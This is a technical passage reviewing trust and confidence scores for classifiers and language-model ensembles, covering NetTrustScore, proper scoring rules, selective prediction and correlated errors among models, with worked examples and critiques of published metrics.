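These methods give every checker the same say, although some deserve more. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, borrow a method that Roger Cooke developed for combining human experts. They first give each model seed questions with known answers and ask it to state a probability for every option. For each subject, model $i$ gets a score and a weight:

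$$s_i = \text{average of } \log p_i(\text{true answer}) \qquad\qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_m \exp(s_m)}$$

Since $\exp(s_i)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the true answers, one confident mistake lowers it a lot. Suppose two models each get nine of ten seed questions right. The first assigns the true answer a probability of .8 on those nine and .2 on the tenth, for a geometric mean of .70. The second assigns it .99 on the nine and .001 on the tenth, for a geometric mean of .50. The first model is more cautious and gets 58% of their combined weight, although the two are equally accurate.

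On a new question, they average the models' probabilities with these weights. The option with the highest average is the answer, and that average is its trust score. They tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The first panel was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4, and the second added four other models. The confident error rate is the percentage of all questions that get a wrong answer with a confidence above .7.

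| Method | Accuracy, 3 models | Confident errors, 3 models | Accuracy, 7 models | Confident errors, 7 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 87.8 | 3.3 | 88.0 | 3.3 |
| Majority vote | 87.0 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 5.0 |
| Equal average | 86.0 | 2.4 | 83.8 | 1.8 |
| Weighted average | 88.0 | 2.3 | 87.8 | 1.8 |

With seven models, the weights recovered the accuracy that voting and equal averaging lost because of the weaker models, but did no better than the best model alone. Confident errors fell by almost half, as they did with an equal average. Averaging also lowers the confidence of right answers, so fewer errors above .7 don't show that the score is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zheng and Zhang don't report AUROC, which would measure that separation.

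The case for unequal weights is stronger when some members are bad. Zheng and Zhang added five artificial members to three real models. Some of the artificial members were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. Accuracy on the economics questions was 67% with equal weights and 89% with weights set by subject.

Unlike the methods above, this one needs labelled questions in every subject. With five seed questions per subject, the seven-model panel was 85.9% accurate on MMLU-Pro, slightly worse than with a single weight per model for all subjects (86.5%). With fifty, its accuracy rose to 87.4%. The weights also apply to a whole subject, so they can't show that a usually reliable model is wrong on a particular question.

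### Weaker checkers and stronger models

Gorbett and Jana did not test a checker less accurate than the first model, and they report cross-model perplexity only for models with up to 8 billion parameters. The evidence from other methods is mixed. On trivia, Hamidieh and colleagues found that answers from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters improved on the self-consistency of Qwen2.5-32B. A single checker less than half the size of Mistral-7B also helped.

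On arithmetic, comparing the most accurate model with weaker ones made its trust score worse. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models, and the total score had an AUROC of .626 on its answers, compared with .727 for its own inconsistency alone. The cross-model term had an AUROC of .346, which means that the other models tended to disagree with Llama more when it was right.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) covers a different arrangement, in which one model writes a review of another's work. A lightweight reviewer had an F1 of 27.0%, compared with 27.1% when the first model reviewed its own work. A more capable reviewer reached 32.3%, but the paper's statistical tests do not settle whether capability explains the difference.

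There is little direct evidence for large commercial models. Hamidieh and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on short factual questions. Using the total instead of self-consistency raised the AUROC from .59 to .70 for GPT-4o and from .53 to .58 for Claude. Both models have since had several successors. Cross-model perplexity also requires the checker's probability for every token of a text it didn't write, which is easy to get from an open model but not always from a commercial one. Anyone using the most capable model available can only check it with a model that is weaker or about as strong, and there is the least evidence for checkers of that kind.

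## Whether a score should penalise caution as well as overconfidence

In the ten-prediction example, the lead classifier puts .96 on a wrong label (prediction C) and only .55 on a right one (prediction J). A good trust score should be low for C. The harm from the low confidence on J is less clear. It doesn't lead anyone to accept a mistake, but it may send a right prediction to a busy reviewer. Anyone who designs an audit score has to decide how much to penalise each fault.

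### The case for penalising both

Wong and colleagues start with a thought experiment. An oracle who knows every answer watches an actor answer questions. They assume that the oracle trusts the actor less the more confident the actor is in a wrong answer, and also less the more hesitant the actor is about a right one. Question-answer trust turns these assumptions into a formula. If $C$ is the confidence in the answer,

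$$\text{question-answer trust} = \begin{cases} C^{\alpha} & \text{if the answer is right} \\ (1-C)^{\beta} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both set to 1, so a right answer given with confidence .9 scores .9 and a wrong answer given with the same confidence scores .1.

An audit score has to give some credit for confidence. If it only penalised confident errors, a classifier could get the best possible result by reporting a confidence of 0 for every prediction.

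Wong and colleagues also appeal to psychology. The most recent study they cite is *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* by Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019). In one experiment, 444 people chose a partner for a task that involved guessing emotions from photographs of faces. One candidate had written that he was confident he did "excellent" in the practice round, and the other that he had probably scored below average. Participants rated how much they wanted each partner on a six-point scale, giving the confident candidate 4.39 and the cautious one 3.19. After they learned that both had scored below average, the confident candidate's rating fell to 2.80, while the cautious one's stayed at 3.19.

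This supports the assumption about confident errors. It is weak evidence about hesitant right answers, because the cautious candidate expected a poor result and got one. Participants rated him lower at first, but they did not yet know how well either candidate had done. Testing the second assumption would have required a candidate who expected to do badly but did well.

The penalty for overconfidence also depended on how the candidate expressed confidence. When participants saw confidence only in a candidate's posture and voice on video, they still preferred the confident candidate, by 2.82 to 2.45, after learning of the poor result. Softmax confidence is more like the written claim, since anyone with the true label can check it.

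The two older papers they cite are about witnesses. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) asked people to choose which of two opposing witnesses to a car accident they believed. The choice depended on whether a witness's confidence matched their accuracy, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained it.

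Question-answer trust doesn't reward confidence for matching accuracy. Suppose a witness is 70% sure of each of ten statements and is right about seven. This witness is perfectly calibrated and gets an average score of .7 × .7 + .3 × .3 = .58. A witness who claims to be certain of all ten and is right about the same seven averages .70.

### NetTrustScore

Wong and colleagues grade a whole network with NetTrustScore. They average question-answer trust over the test images of each true class, then average those results, weighting each class by its frequency. If the class frequencies come from the same test set, NetTrustScore equals the average trust over all the test images. They computed it for four image classifiers on 2,500 ImageNet photographs.

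| Network | Right answers | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | .887 | .565 | .776 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | .845 | .493 | .739 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | .839 | .502 | .723 |
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | .839 | .515 | .713 |

The other columns are enough to rebuild the score. ResNet-50 averages .887 on its right answers and 1 − .565 = .435 on its wrong ones, so

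$$.756 \times .887 + .244 \times .435 = .777$$

which matches the published .776 apart from rounding.

ResNet-50 is 6.9 percentage points more accurate at labelling photographs than MobileNet-V2, a much smaller network, but its NetTrustScore is only 0.037 higher. Wong and colleagues attribute the small difference in scores to ResNet-50 being more confident when it is wrong. A calculation supports this explanation. If MobileNet-V2 had been as confident in its errors as ResNet-50, its score would have been 0.717 and the difference about 0.06.

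The two averages come from different sets of photographs, though. ResNet-50 made about 610 errors and MobileNet-V2 about 780. MobileNet-V2 may look less overconfident partly because its errors include photographs that ResNet-50 gets right. NetTrustScore also ranks the four networks in the same order as accuracy does, so a user would have picked the same network using either measure.

### The trust matrix

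A single number can't show which mistakes a network makes with confidence. Hryniowski and colleagues therefore break the score down into a trust matrix, with a cell for every pair of predicted and true labels. Each cell contains the average question-answer trust for the images with that pair. If a network labels three photographs of cats as "dog" with confidences of .9, .8 and .7, the cell for predicted "dog" and true "cat" contains (.1 + .2 + .3)/3 = .2.

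A low value in a diagonal cell of the trust matrix means overcaution, because those cells cover right answers. A low value in any other cell means overconfidence in a wrong answer. Unlike a confusion matrix, which shows how often a network mistakes cats for dogs, the trust matrix shows how confident the network was when it made that mistake.

ResNet-50 was very overconfident when it confused street signs and switches. When it confused laptops and water bottles, its confidence was low, so its trust scores there are high even though the answers are wrong. Hryniowski and colleagues suggest collecting more training data for the overconfident errors and adding another classifier to sort out the low-confidence ones, since low confidence already gives a warning.

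The cells don't show how many images they contain. With 50 classes, there would be 2,450 cells off the diagonal, four times the number of errors ResNet-50 made, so many cells would be empty or depend on a single photograph. An engineer should also look at the counts before collecting more pictures of street signs.

### Auditing the ten predictions

The same formula can evaluate trust scores other than softmax confidence. The table applies it to the ten-prediction example with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, first with softmax confidence as $C$ and then with vote share.

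| Prediction | Outcome | Softmax confidence | Audit score | Vote share | Audit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | .99 | .99 | 1 | 1 |
| B | right | .97 | .97 | 1 | 1 |
| C | wrong | .96 | .04 | .4 | .6 |
| D | right | .93 | .93 | .8 | .8 |
| E | wrong | .90 | .10 | 1 | 0 |
| F | right | .85 | .85 | 1 | 1 |
| G | right | .78 | .78 | .2 | .2 |
| H | right | .70 | .70 | .8 | .8 |
| I | wrong | .62 | .38 | .4 | .6 |
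| J | right | .55 | .55 | .6 | .6 |
| Mean | | .825 | .629 | .72 | .66 |

Vote share does slightly better overall, but the two scores fail on different predictions. On C, vote share avoids most of the overconfidence because only two of the five models give the wrong label. On G, it is far too cautious because only the lead classifier is right. The gain on C (.56) and the loss on G (.58) almost cancel out. E scores 0 because all five models make the same mistake.

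### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose someone ignored both columns and reported a confidence of 1 for all ten predictions. The seven right ones would score 1 and the three wrong ones 0, for a mean of .70. That mean is higher than those for softmax confidence and vote share, although identical confidences don't help a reviewer choose which predictions to check.

This isn't a quirk of the example. If a prediction has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected question-answer trust is

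$$pC + (1-p)(1-C) = (1-p) + (2p-1)C$$

The expected score is highest at $C = 1$ when $p$ is above one half, because $2p - 1$ is then positive, and at $C = 0$ when $p$ is below one half. A prediction with a 70% chance of being right therefore gets a higher expected score from a reported confidence of 1 than from an honest .7. So a developer who tuned a network's confidences to maximise NetTrustScore would make it more overconfident on most of its predictions.

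Exaggerating every confidence can still lower a model's score. If ResNet-50 had given every label a confidence of 1, its score would have equalled its accuracy, .756, which is lower than the .776 it got. Its right answers would have raised the score by .085, but its wrong answers would have lowered it by .106. The gain comes from exaggerating only where $p$ is above one half.

A calibrated classifier that gives half its predictions a confidence of .9 and the other half .3 shows the difference:

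| Reported confidence | Score where $p = .9$ | Score where $p = .3$ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: .9 and .3 | .82 | .58 | .70 |
| 1 for everything | .90 | .30 | .60 |
| 1 where $p = .9$, honest elsewhere | .90 | .58 | .74 |
| 1 where $p = .9$, 0 elsewhere | .90 | .70 | .80 |

Changing the exponents doesn't fix the problem. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal some number $a$ between 0 and 1, the best report satisfies

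$$\frac{C}{1-C} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

With $p = .7$ and $a = .5$, the best report squares the odds from 7 to 3 to 49 to 9, giving a probability of 49/58, or .845. This is less extreme than 1 but still too high. The best report approaches the honest one as $a$ approaches 0, but at $a = 0$ every prediction scores 1, so the audit is useless.

Wong and colleagues use NetTrustScore to compare finished networks, not to train them. The problem is less serious if nobody adjusts a network to improve its score, but one of two equally accurate networks may still score higher because it overstates its confidence.

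### Scores that make honesty the best policy

A scoring rule is called proper if an honest report gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. Applied to the confidence in a single prediction, they are

$$\text{Brier} = \begin{cases} (1-C)^2 & \text{if right} \\ C^2 & \text{if wrong} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{logarithmic} = \begin{cases} -\log C & \text{if right} \\ -\log(1-C) & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

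For both, lower is better. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-C)^2 + (1-p)C^2 = (C-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when $C = p$. For the logarithmic score, setting the derivative of the expected value to zero also gives $C = p$.

The next table gives the expected scores for a prediction that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Reported confidence | Question-answer trust (higher is better) | With both exponents .5 (higher is better) | Brier (lower is better) | Logarithmic (lower is better) |
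|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .50 | .707 | .25 | .69 |
| .70 | .58 | .750 | .21 | .61 |
| .845 | .64 | .762 | .23 | .68 |
| .90 | .66 | .759 | .25 | .76 |
| 1.00 | .70 | .700 | .30 | infinite |

The Brier and logarithmic scores also penalise correct answers given with low confidence. A correct answer given with a confidence of .55 has a Brier score of .20, compared with almost 0 at .99. So the view that caution should be penalised is no reason to prefer question-answer trust. For the prediction in the table, the Brier score penalises a report that is .2 too low as much as one that is .2 too high, while the logarithmic score penalises the high report more.

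Here is how four ways of reporting confidence fare on the ten predictions.

| Reported confidence | Question-answer trust (higher is better) | Brier (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for everything | .70 | .30 |
| Vote share | .66 | .22 |
| Softmax confidence | .629 | .249 |
| .7 for everything | .58 | .21 |

Question-answer trust ranks full confidence in every prediction first, while the Brier score ranks it last. The Brier score ranks a confidence of 0.7 in every prediction first, which is the share of predictions that are correct. Giving every prediction the same confidence can't show which ones are more likely to be wrong, so someone who needs to find errors should also measure how well the confidence values rank correct predictions above incorrect ones.

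The logarithmic score is infinite for vote share because of prediction E, where all five models agree on a wrong label. Five votes can't justify complete certainty, so the penalty is defensible even if it seems harsh. A user can avoid an infinite score by adding one imaginary vote for the label and one against it, which turns five votes out of five into six out of seven.

The logarithmic score is the same as the negative log-likelihood. Networks are trained to minimise it and still become overconfident, because near-certainty is justified on training examples that a network already labels correctly, but not on new ones. An audit therefore has to use examples that the network didn't train on.

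### When an error costs more than a review

In medicine, a confident wrong diagnosis may do far more harm than a hesitant right one. Wong and colleagues suggest raising $\beta$ in such cases to penalise overconfidence more. But a higher $\beta$ takes the least from the most confident errors, because their scores are already close to 0. The three wrong softmax predictions in the example show this:

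| Wrong prediction | Confidence | Score with $\beta = 1$ | Score with $\beta = 2$ | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | .96 | .04 | .002 | .04 |
| E | .90 | .10 | .01 | .09 |
| I | .62 | .38 | .14 | .24 |

The hesitant error on I loses six times as many points as the confident error on C. A higher $\beta$ does not remove the incentive to exaggerate either. With $\alpha = 1$ and any $\beta$ of 1 or more, the best report is still 1 whenever $p$ is above one half.

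Another approach is to keep the confidence honest and account for the costs when deciding what to do with the prediction. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, or Don't Predict*, credit Chow (1970) with first describing the trade-off between the cost of errors and the cost of rejecting predictions. In its simplest form, Chow's rule assumes that an accepted error costs $e$, a review costs $r$, and a review always finds the right label. Accepting a prediction has an expected cost of $(1-p)e$, so it is cheaper than a review when

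$$p > 1 - \frac{r}{e}$$

If an error is four times as bad as a review, the system should accept predictions that have more than a 75% chance of being right. If it is fifty times as bad, the cutoff rises to 98%. A network that maximised question-answer trust would report a confidence of 1 when its prediction had more than a 50% chance of being right, and 0 otherwise. That 50% threshold is Chow's cutoff when an error is only twice as bad as a review, an assumption that is hard to defend for a medical diagnosis.

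The rule also penalises caution, because a right prediction that falls below the cutoff leads to an unnecessary review, a loss of $r$. A wrong prediction above the cutoff adds a loss of $e - r$, since a review would have prevented the error. With $e = 50$ and $r = 1$, the loss is 49 for overconfidence and 1 for overcaution. Caution matters only if it moves a prediction across the cutoff. With a cutoff of .75, a right prediction adds no loss at a confidence of either .85 or .99, but question-answer trust scores the two differently.

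Chow's rule only works if the confidences are honest. Take the ten predictions with $e = 4$ and $r = 1$, so the cutoff is .75:

| Policy | Accepted | Errors accepted | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 10 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Softmax confidence above .75 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Vote share above .75 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Using softmax confidence gives a higher total penalty than reviewing everything, because C and E pass the cutoff with confidences that are too high. Using vote share sends C for review but also sends G unnecessarily, which is worthwhile at these penalties.

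Real reviewers also make mistakes, and they may stop looking carefully if they keep receiving correct predictions. Overcaution may therefore do more harm than the time spent on a single review suggests. Both problems are reasons to set the penalties from experience.

### CWSA and the underconfident model

Shahnazari and colleagues object that the Brier and logarithmic scores assume a system acts on every prediction, although many systems reject the doubtful ones. Their alternative, confidence-weighted selective accuracy (CWSA), counts only predictions with a confidence of at least $\tau$. Each gets a weight that rises from 0 at the threshold to 1 at full confidence:

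$$\phi(C) = \frac{C - \tau}{1 - \tau}$$

CWSA adds the weights of the correct predictions, subtracts the weights of the wrong ones, and divides by the number of predictions accepted. A variant, CWSA+, leaves out the subtraction.

CWSA has much in common with question-answer trust. With $\tau = .5$, the weight is $2C - 1$, so a right prediction adds $2C - 1$ and a wrong one subtracts it. If all the confidences are at least .5, this gives

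$$\text{CWSA} = 2 \times (\text{mean question-answer trust}) - 1$$

For softmax confidence on the ten predictions, that is 2 × .629 − 1 = .258. CWSA therefore has the same weakness, since among accepted predictions exaggeration raises the expected score whenever $p$ is above one half. CWSA+ does not penalise errors, so exaggeration raises the expected score even for predictions that are probably wrong.

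Shahnazari and colleagues tested their metrics on simulated classifiers, including one that was usually right but had low confidence in every prediction. At a threshold of .5, more than 94% of its accepted predictions were right, but its CWSA was .03 and its CWSA+ never rose above .095. They regard these low scores as a strength of the metrics, because a user can't act decisively on a model that is never confident.

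The penalty seems excessive given how the random classifier, which guessed among three classes, scored. At the same threshold, it was right on 34% of accepted predictions and had a CWSA+ of .165. CWSA+ therefore scores random guessing above an underconfident model that is nearly always right. CWSA at least scores the random classifier lower, at −.11.

CWSA was higher for the "overconfident" model than for the "calibrated" one at six of the seven thresholds listed, although the two were about equally accurate, at 94.3% and 93.8%. At a threshold of .5, it was .797 for the overconfident model and .731 for the calibrated one. The calibrated model was meant to give right answers confidences between .8 and 1 and wrong answers confidences between .5 and .7, so that its errors would be easy to find. The overconfident model drew every confidence from between .9 and 1, whether the answer was right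 or wrong.

The names are confusing, because the "overconfident" model's average confidence of about .95 was close to its accuracy. Shahnazari and colleagues report a gap between confidence and accuracy of only .007 for this model, against .13 for the "calibrated" one. But the "calibrated" model is far better at separating right predictions from wrong ones, which a system that rejects predictions needs to do. If the confidences follow the stated ranges, the "calibrated" model also has the better Brier score, at about .035 against .055.

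Some of the published figures don't fit the formulas. At a threshold of .99, all the predictions accepted from the "calibrated" model were right, so CWSA and CWSA+ should be equal, but the published values are .029 and .507. The paper's results at high thresholds are therefore doubtful, although those at .5 for these two models fit the formulas and the stated ranges.

CWSA also doesn't penalise a classifier for rejecting too many predictions. A classifier that accepted one prediction in a thousand, with full confidence, and got it right would have a perfect CWSA of 1. A user therefore also needs to know the classifier's coverage.

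### Caution before the true label is known

Wong and colleagues criticise earlier uncertainty estimates for ignoring whether a prediction was right, but a running system can't use that information.

*Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models* (Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a live trust score that penalises both overconfidence and overcaution, but the system uses two scores. It computes the neighbour trust score while running without labels, and uses NetTrustScore only for evaluation on labelled data.

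The live rule flags a prediction as overconfident if the softmax confidence is between .65 and .95 and the neighbour trust score is below 1. No rule flags a low confidence as too cautious. The system also treats any confidence above .95 as trustworthy, so it would miss prediction C and the errors made with 99% confidence that motivate much of this research.

A person then labels 15 of the flagged images, and the system retrains on altered copies of them. On corrupted images of digits and clothing, this improved accuracy and NetTrustScore more than labelling 15 random images did. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of flagging, because the random version left out the altered copies. Higher accuracy also raises NetTrustScore, so the increase doesn't show that the network became more confident in its correct predictions.

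A classifier may be overcautious when its softmax confidence is low but neighbours or other models strongly agree with it. On H, for example, the lead classifier has a confidence of .70 and four of the five models give its label. A user could reasonably raise the trust score on H, but the same reasoning would raise it on E, where all five models are wrong.

It might be tempting to run the audit without labels by treating the majority's answer as the truth. In the ten-prediction example, that would mean counting the lead classifier as right whenever at least three of the five models give its label. Eight predictions would keep their audit scores, and two would change:

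| Prediction | Softmax confidence | Audit score with the true label | Audit score with the majority as truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | .90 | .10 | .90 |
| G | .78 | .78 | .22 |

The mean would rise from .629 to .653, so the overall result would look normal. But the audit would reward the lead classifier for an error that every model makes, and mark it as overconfident on the one prediction that only it gets right. A developer who tuned the classifier to improve this score would train it to lower its confidence whenever it disagreed with the others, even when it alone was right.

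## Whether models make the same mistakes

All five models give prediction E the same wrong label, so counting their votes can't expose the error. Agreement is trustworthy only if such cases are rare. They would be very rare if models erred independently, but even a modest amount of shared error changes that.

### Five models at 80%

Suppose five models work on a two-class task and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are right with probability $.8^5 = .32768$ and all five are wrong with probability $.2^5 = .00032$. A unanimous label is therefore right with probability

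$$\frac{.32768}{.32768 + .00032} = .999$$

Now suppose that all five err together on 10% of inputs. To stay at 80% overall, each model has to err on one in nine of the other inputs, because $.1 + .9 \times 1/9 = .2$. If the errors on those other inputs are independent, a unanimous label is right with probability

$$\frac{.9 \times (8/9)^5}{.9 \times (8/9)^5 + .1 + .9 \times (1/9)^5} = \frac{.4994}{.5995} = .833$$

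That is little better than a single model's 80%. The table gives the chance that a label is right for each number of votes.

| Models giving the label (of 5) | Right if errors are independent | Right if all five err together on 10% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Shared errors reduce reliability in the top row. In the last column, a label with four votes is more reliable than a unanimous one, because the dissenting vote rules out the inputs on which all five models err together. Unanimous labels become even less reliable as models are added. They are right 86.5% of the time with two models but only 46% with twenty, since twenty models rarely all agree except on their shared errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) mentions related work on this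 "paradox of unanimity". The shared errors in this example mislead every model, whereas a hard input in practice usually misleads most of them but not all.

The same paper gives the chance that $K$ independent advisers disagree at all as $1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the chance that each is right. For five models that are each right 80% of the time, this is 67%. With the shared errors above, it would be only 40%. A user who knows how accurate the models are can therefore treat less disagreement than the formula predicts as a warning that they share errors.

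### Two training runs of the same network

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2022) examines how often two copies of a network disagree. (This is not the Jiang who proposed the neighbour trust score.) The researchers trained 100 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, varying only the starting weights. On average, a network was wrong on 33.7% of test images, and two networks disagreed on 30.7%. When the networks learned from different photographs, the error was 34.1% and the disagreement was 35.4%.

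The two rates are provably equal, on average over training runs, if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated. The ensemble is calibrated if, among the inputs that a fraction $q$ of runs would put in class A, a fraction $q$ belong to class A.

The proof takes one such group of inputs at a time. With two classes, A and B, two random runs disagree if the first chooses A and the second B, or the reverse:

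$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

A fraction $q$ of the group belongs to A, and a random run gets those inputs wrong with probability $1-q$. The remaining $1-q$ belong to B, and a random run gets those wrong with probability $q$. The error rate is therefore $2q(1-q)$, the same as the rate at which two runs disagree. For $q = .9$, both rates are 18%. They match because the true label behaves like the vote of one more run, and since they match in every group, they match overall.

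The disagreement rate matches the error rate over a group of inputs, but not on each input. In the group with $q = .9$, two runs disagree 18% of the time on every input. But a random run is wrong 10% of the time on inputs whose true label is A and 90% of the time on those whose true label is B, and the votes look the same for both. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal had already found many inputs with more disagreement than error and many with less, and the differences roughly cancelled out. Disagreement therefore can't separate right labels from wrong ones at the same $q$, but it still helps to rank predictions when the ensemble is calibrated, because the majority label is wrong 10% of the time at $q = .9$ and 40% at $q = .6$.

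The theorem also implies that training runs share many errors. On a two-class task, two models disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If each has an error rate $\varepsilon$ and both are wrong on a fraction $s$ of inputs, they disagree on $2(\varepsilon - s)$. By the theorem, this equals $\varepsilon$, so $s = \varepsilon/2$ and each run repeats half of the other's errors. At an error rate of 20%, both would be wrong on 10% of inputs, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. With ten classes, two networks can both be wrong and still disagree, so the calculation gives only a lower bound on $s$. The networks that differed in starting weights must both have been wrong on at least 18% of images, compared with 11% if their errors were independent.

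A disagreement rate close to the error rate doesn't show that an ensemble is calibrated, either. In the five-model example with shared errors, two models disagree on 17.8% of inputs and each is wrong on 20%. Yet with an unlimited number of such models, every unanimous label would be wrong.

### When the data change

Calibration on ordinary test data may not hold when the inputs change. Suppose that after a change, when 90% of runs choose the same label, that label is right only 60% of the time. Two runs still disagree on 18% of these inputs, but the error rate rises to $.6 \times .1 + .4 \times .9 = .42$, an increase that can't be detected from the disagreement rate.

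In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues reported in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that calibration got worse as test data moved further from the training data. The calibration of ensembles also got worse, but less than that of most alternatives.

Jiang and colleagues tested their result on pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on all four. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the disagreement rate roughly matched the error rate, except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. Schirmer and colleagues' later estimates for corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs are also fairly encouraging.

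In practice, it is hard to know which case applies. Jiang and colleagues concede that they can't say in advance when an ensemble will be calibrated, and that checking requires labelled test data. A user with those labels can measure the error rate directly.

### Shared errors in language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models, including those from different companies, make the same mistakes. They used answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

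When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but tempting options skew a vote between models just as badly as shared gaps in knowledge do.

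Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Models with the same developer or underlying design agreed more often on errors, but models with neither in common still shared many.

More recent tests also found that models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a mean correlation of .77 between their errors. It cites correlations of .1 to .3 for human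 forecasters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors do to a vote. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The true label was the majority view of 100 people. For each pair of models, he computed the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models err on exactly the same items. The mean was .39, close to the .44 in the five-model example with shared errors. He converts this into a number of effective votes:

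$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $\bar\rho$ is the mean correlation. Nine models with a correlation of .39 are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of further models with the same correlation could bring the total above 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those, all nine gave the same wrong label. Much of this is explained by a shared tendency to answer "contradiction" wrongly, which accounted for 51% of the mistakes on the items that all nine got wrong. Changing the wording of the question or the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to .46.

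### Whether better models share more errors

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when different companies developed them. In their regression on the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong. The rate rises to 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average.

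Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reach the same conclusion with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show. It also uses the full probabilities. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$, the observed agreement is

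$$c_{\text{obs}} = \text{average over questions of } \sum_o p_1(o)\, p_2(o)$$

To get the expected agreement, write $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ for the average probability that each model gives to the right option, and suppose each spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. With $m$ options per question,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1} \qquad\qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

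A similarity of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. If both models assign an average probability of .8 to the correct answer on four-option questions, the expected agreement is .653. An observed agreement of .75 then gives a similarity of .28.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on two collections of hard questions. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

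*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the most recent test, in which newer models judged which of two responses was better, a two-class task. The table gives the average accuracy and error correlation for 400 general pairs and 300 pairs about safety.

| Judges | Accuracy, general | Correlation, general | Accuracy, safety | Correlation, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
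| Five small open models | .66 | .20 | .65 | .29 |
| Three Gemini models | .87 | .42 | .65 | .32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | .92 | .56 | .71 | .60 |

The three most accurate judges share the most errors, although they come from three different companies. The safety pairs also fit this pattern. On those pairs, the Gemini models were no more accurate than the small models, and their errors were about as correlated as the small models' errors.

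Wrong labels in the data could explain part of this. When a pair is mislabeled, every judge that chooses the better response appears to err, so accurate judges appear to make the same mistakes. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, judges that appear 92% accurate would show a correlation of .56, which matches the figure for the general pairs. Explaining the .60 on the safety pairs would require nearly a quarter of the labels to be wrong. That seems too many to be labeling mistakes, though people do disagree about which response is safer. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of labels at random barely changed the correlation among the small models, but those models make so many real errors that the few added by wrong labels matter less.

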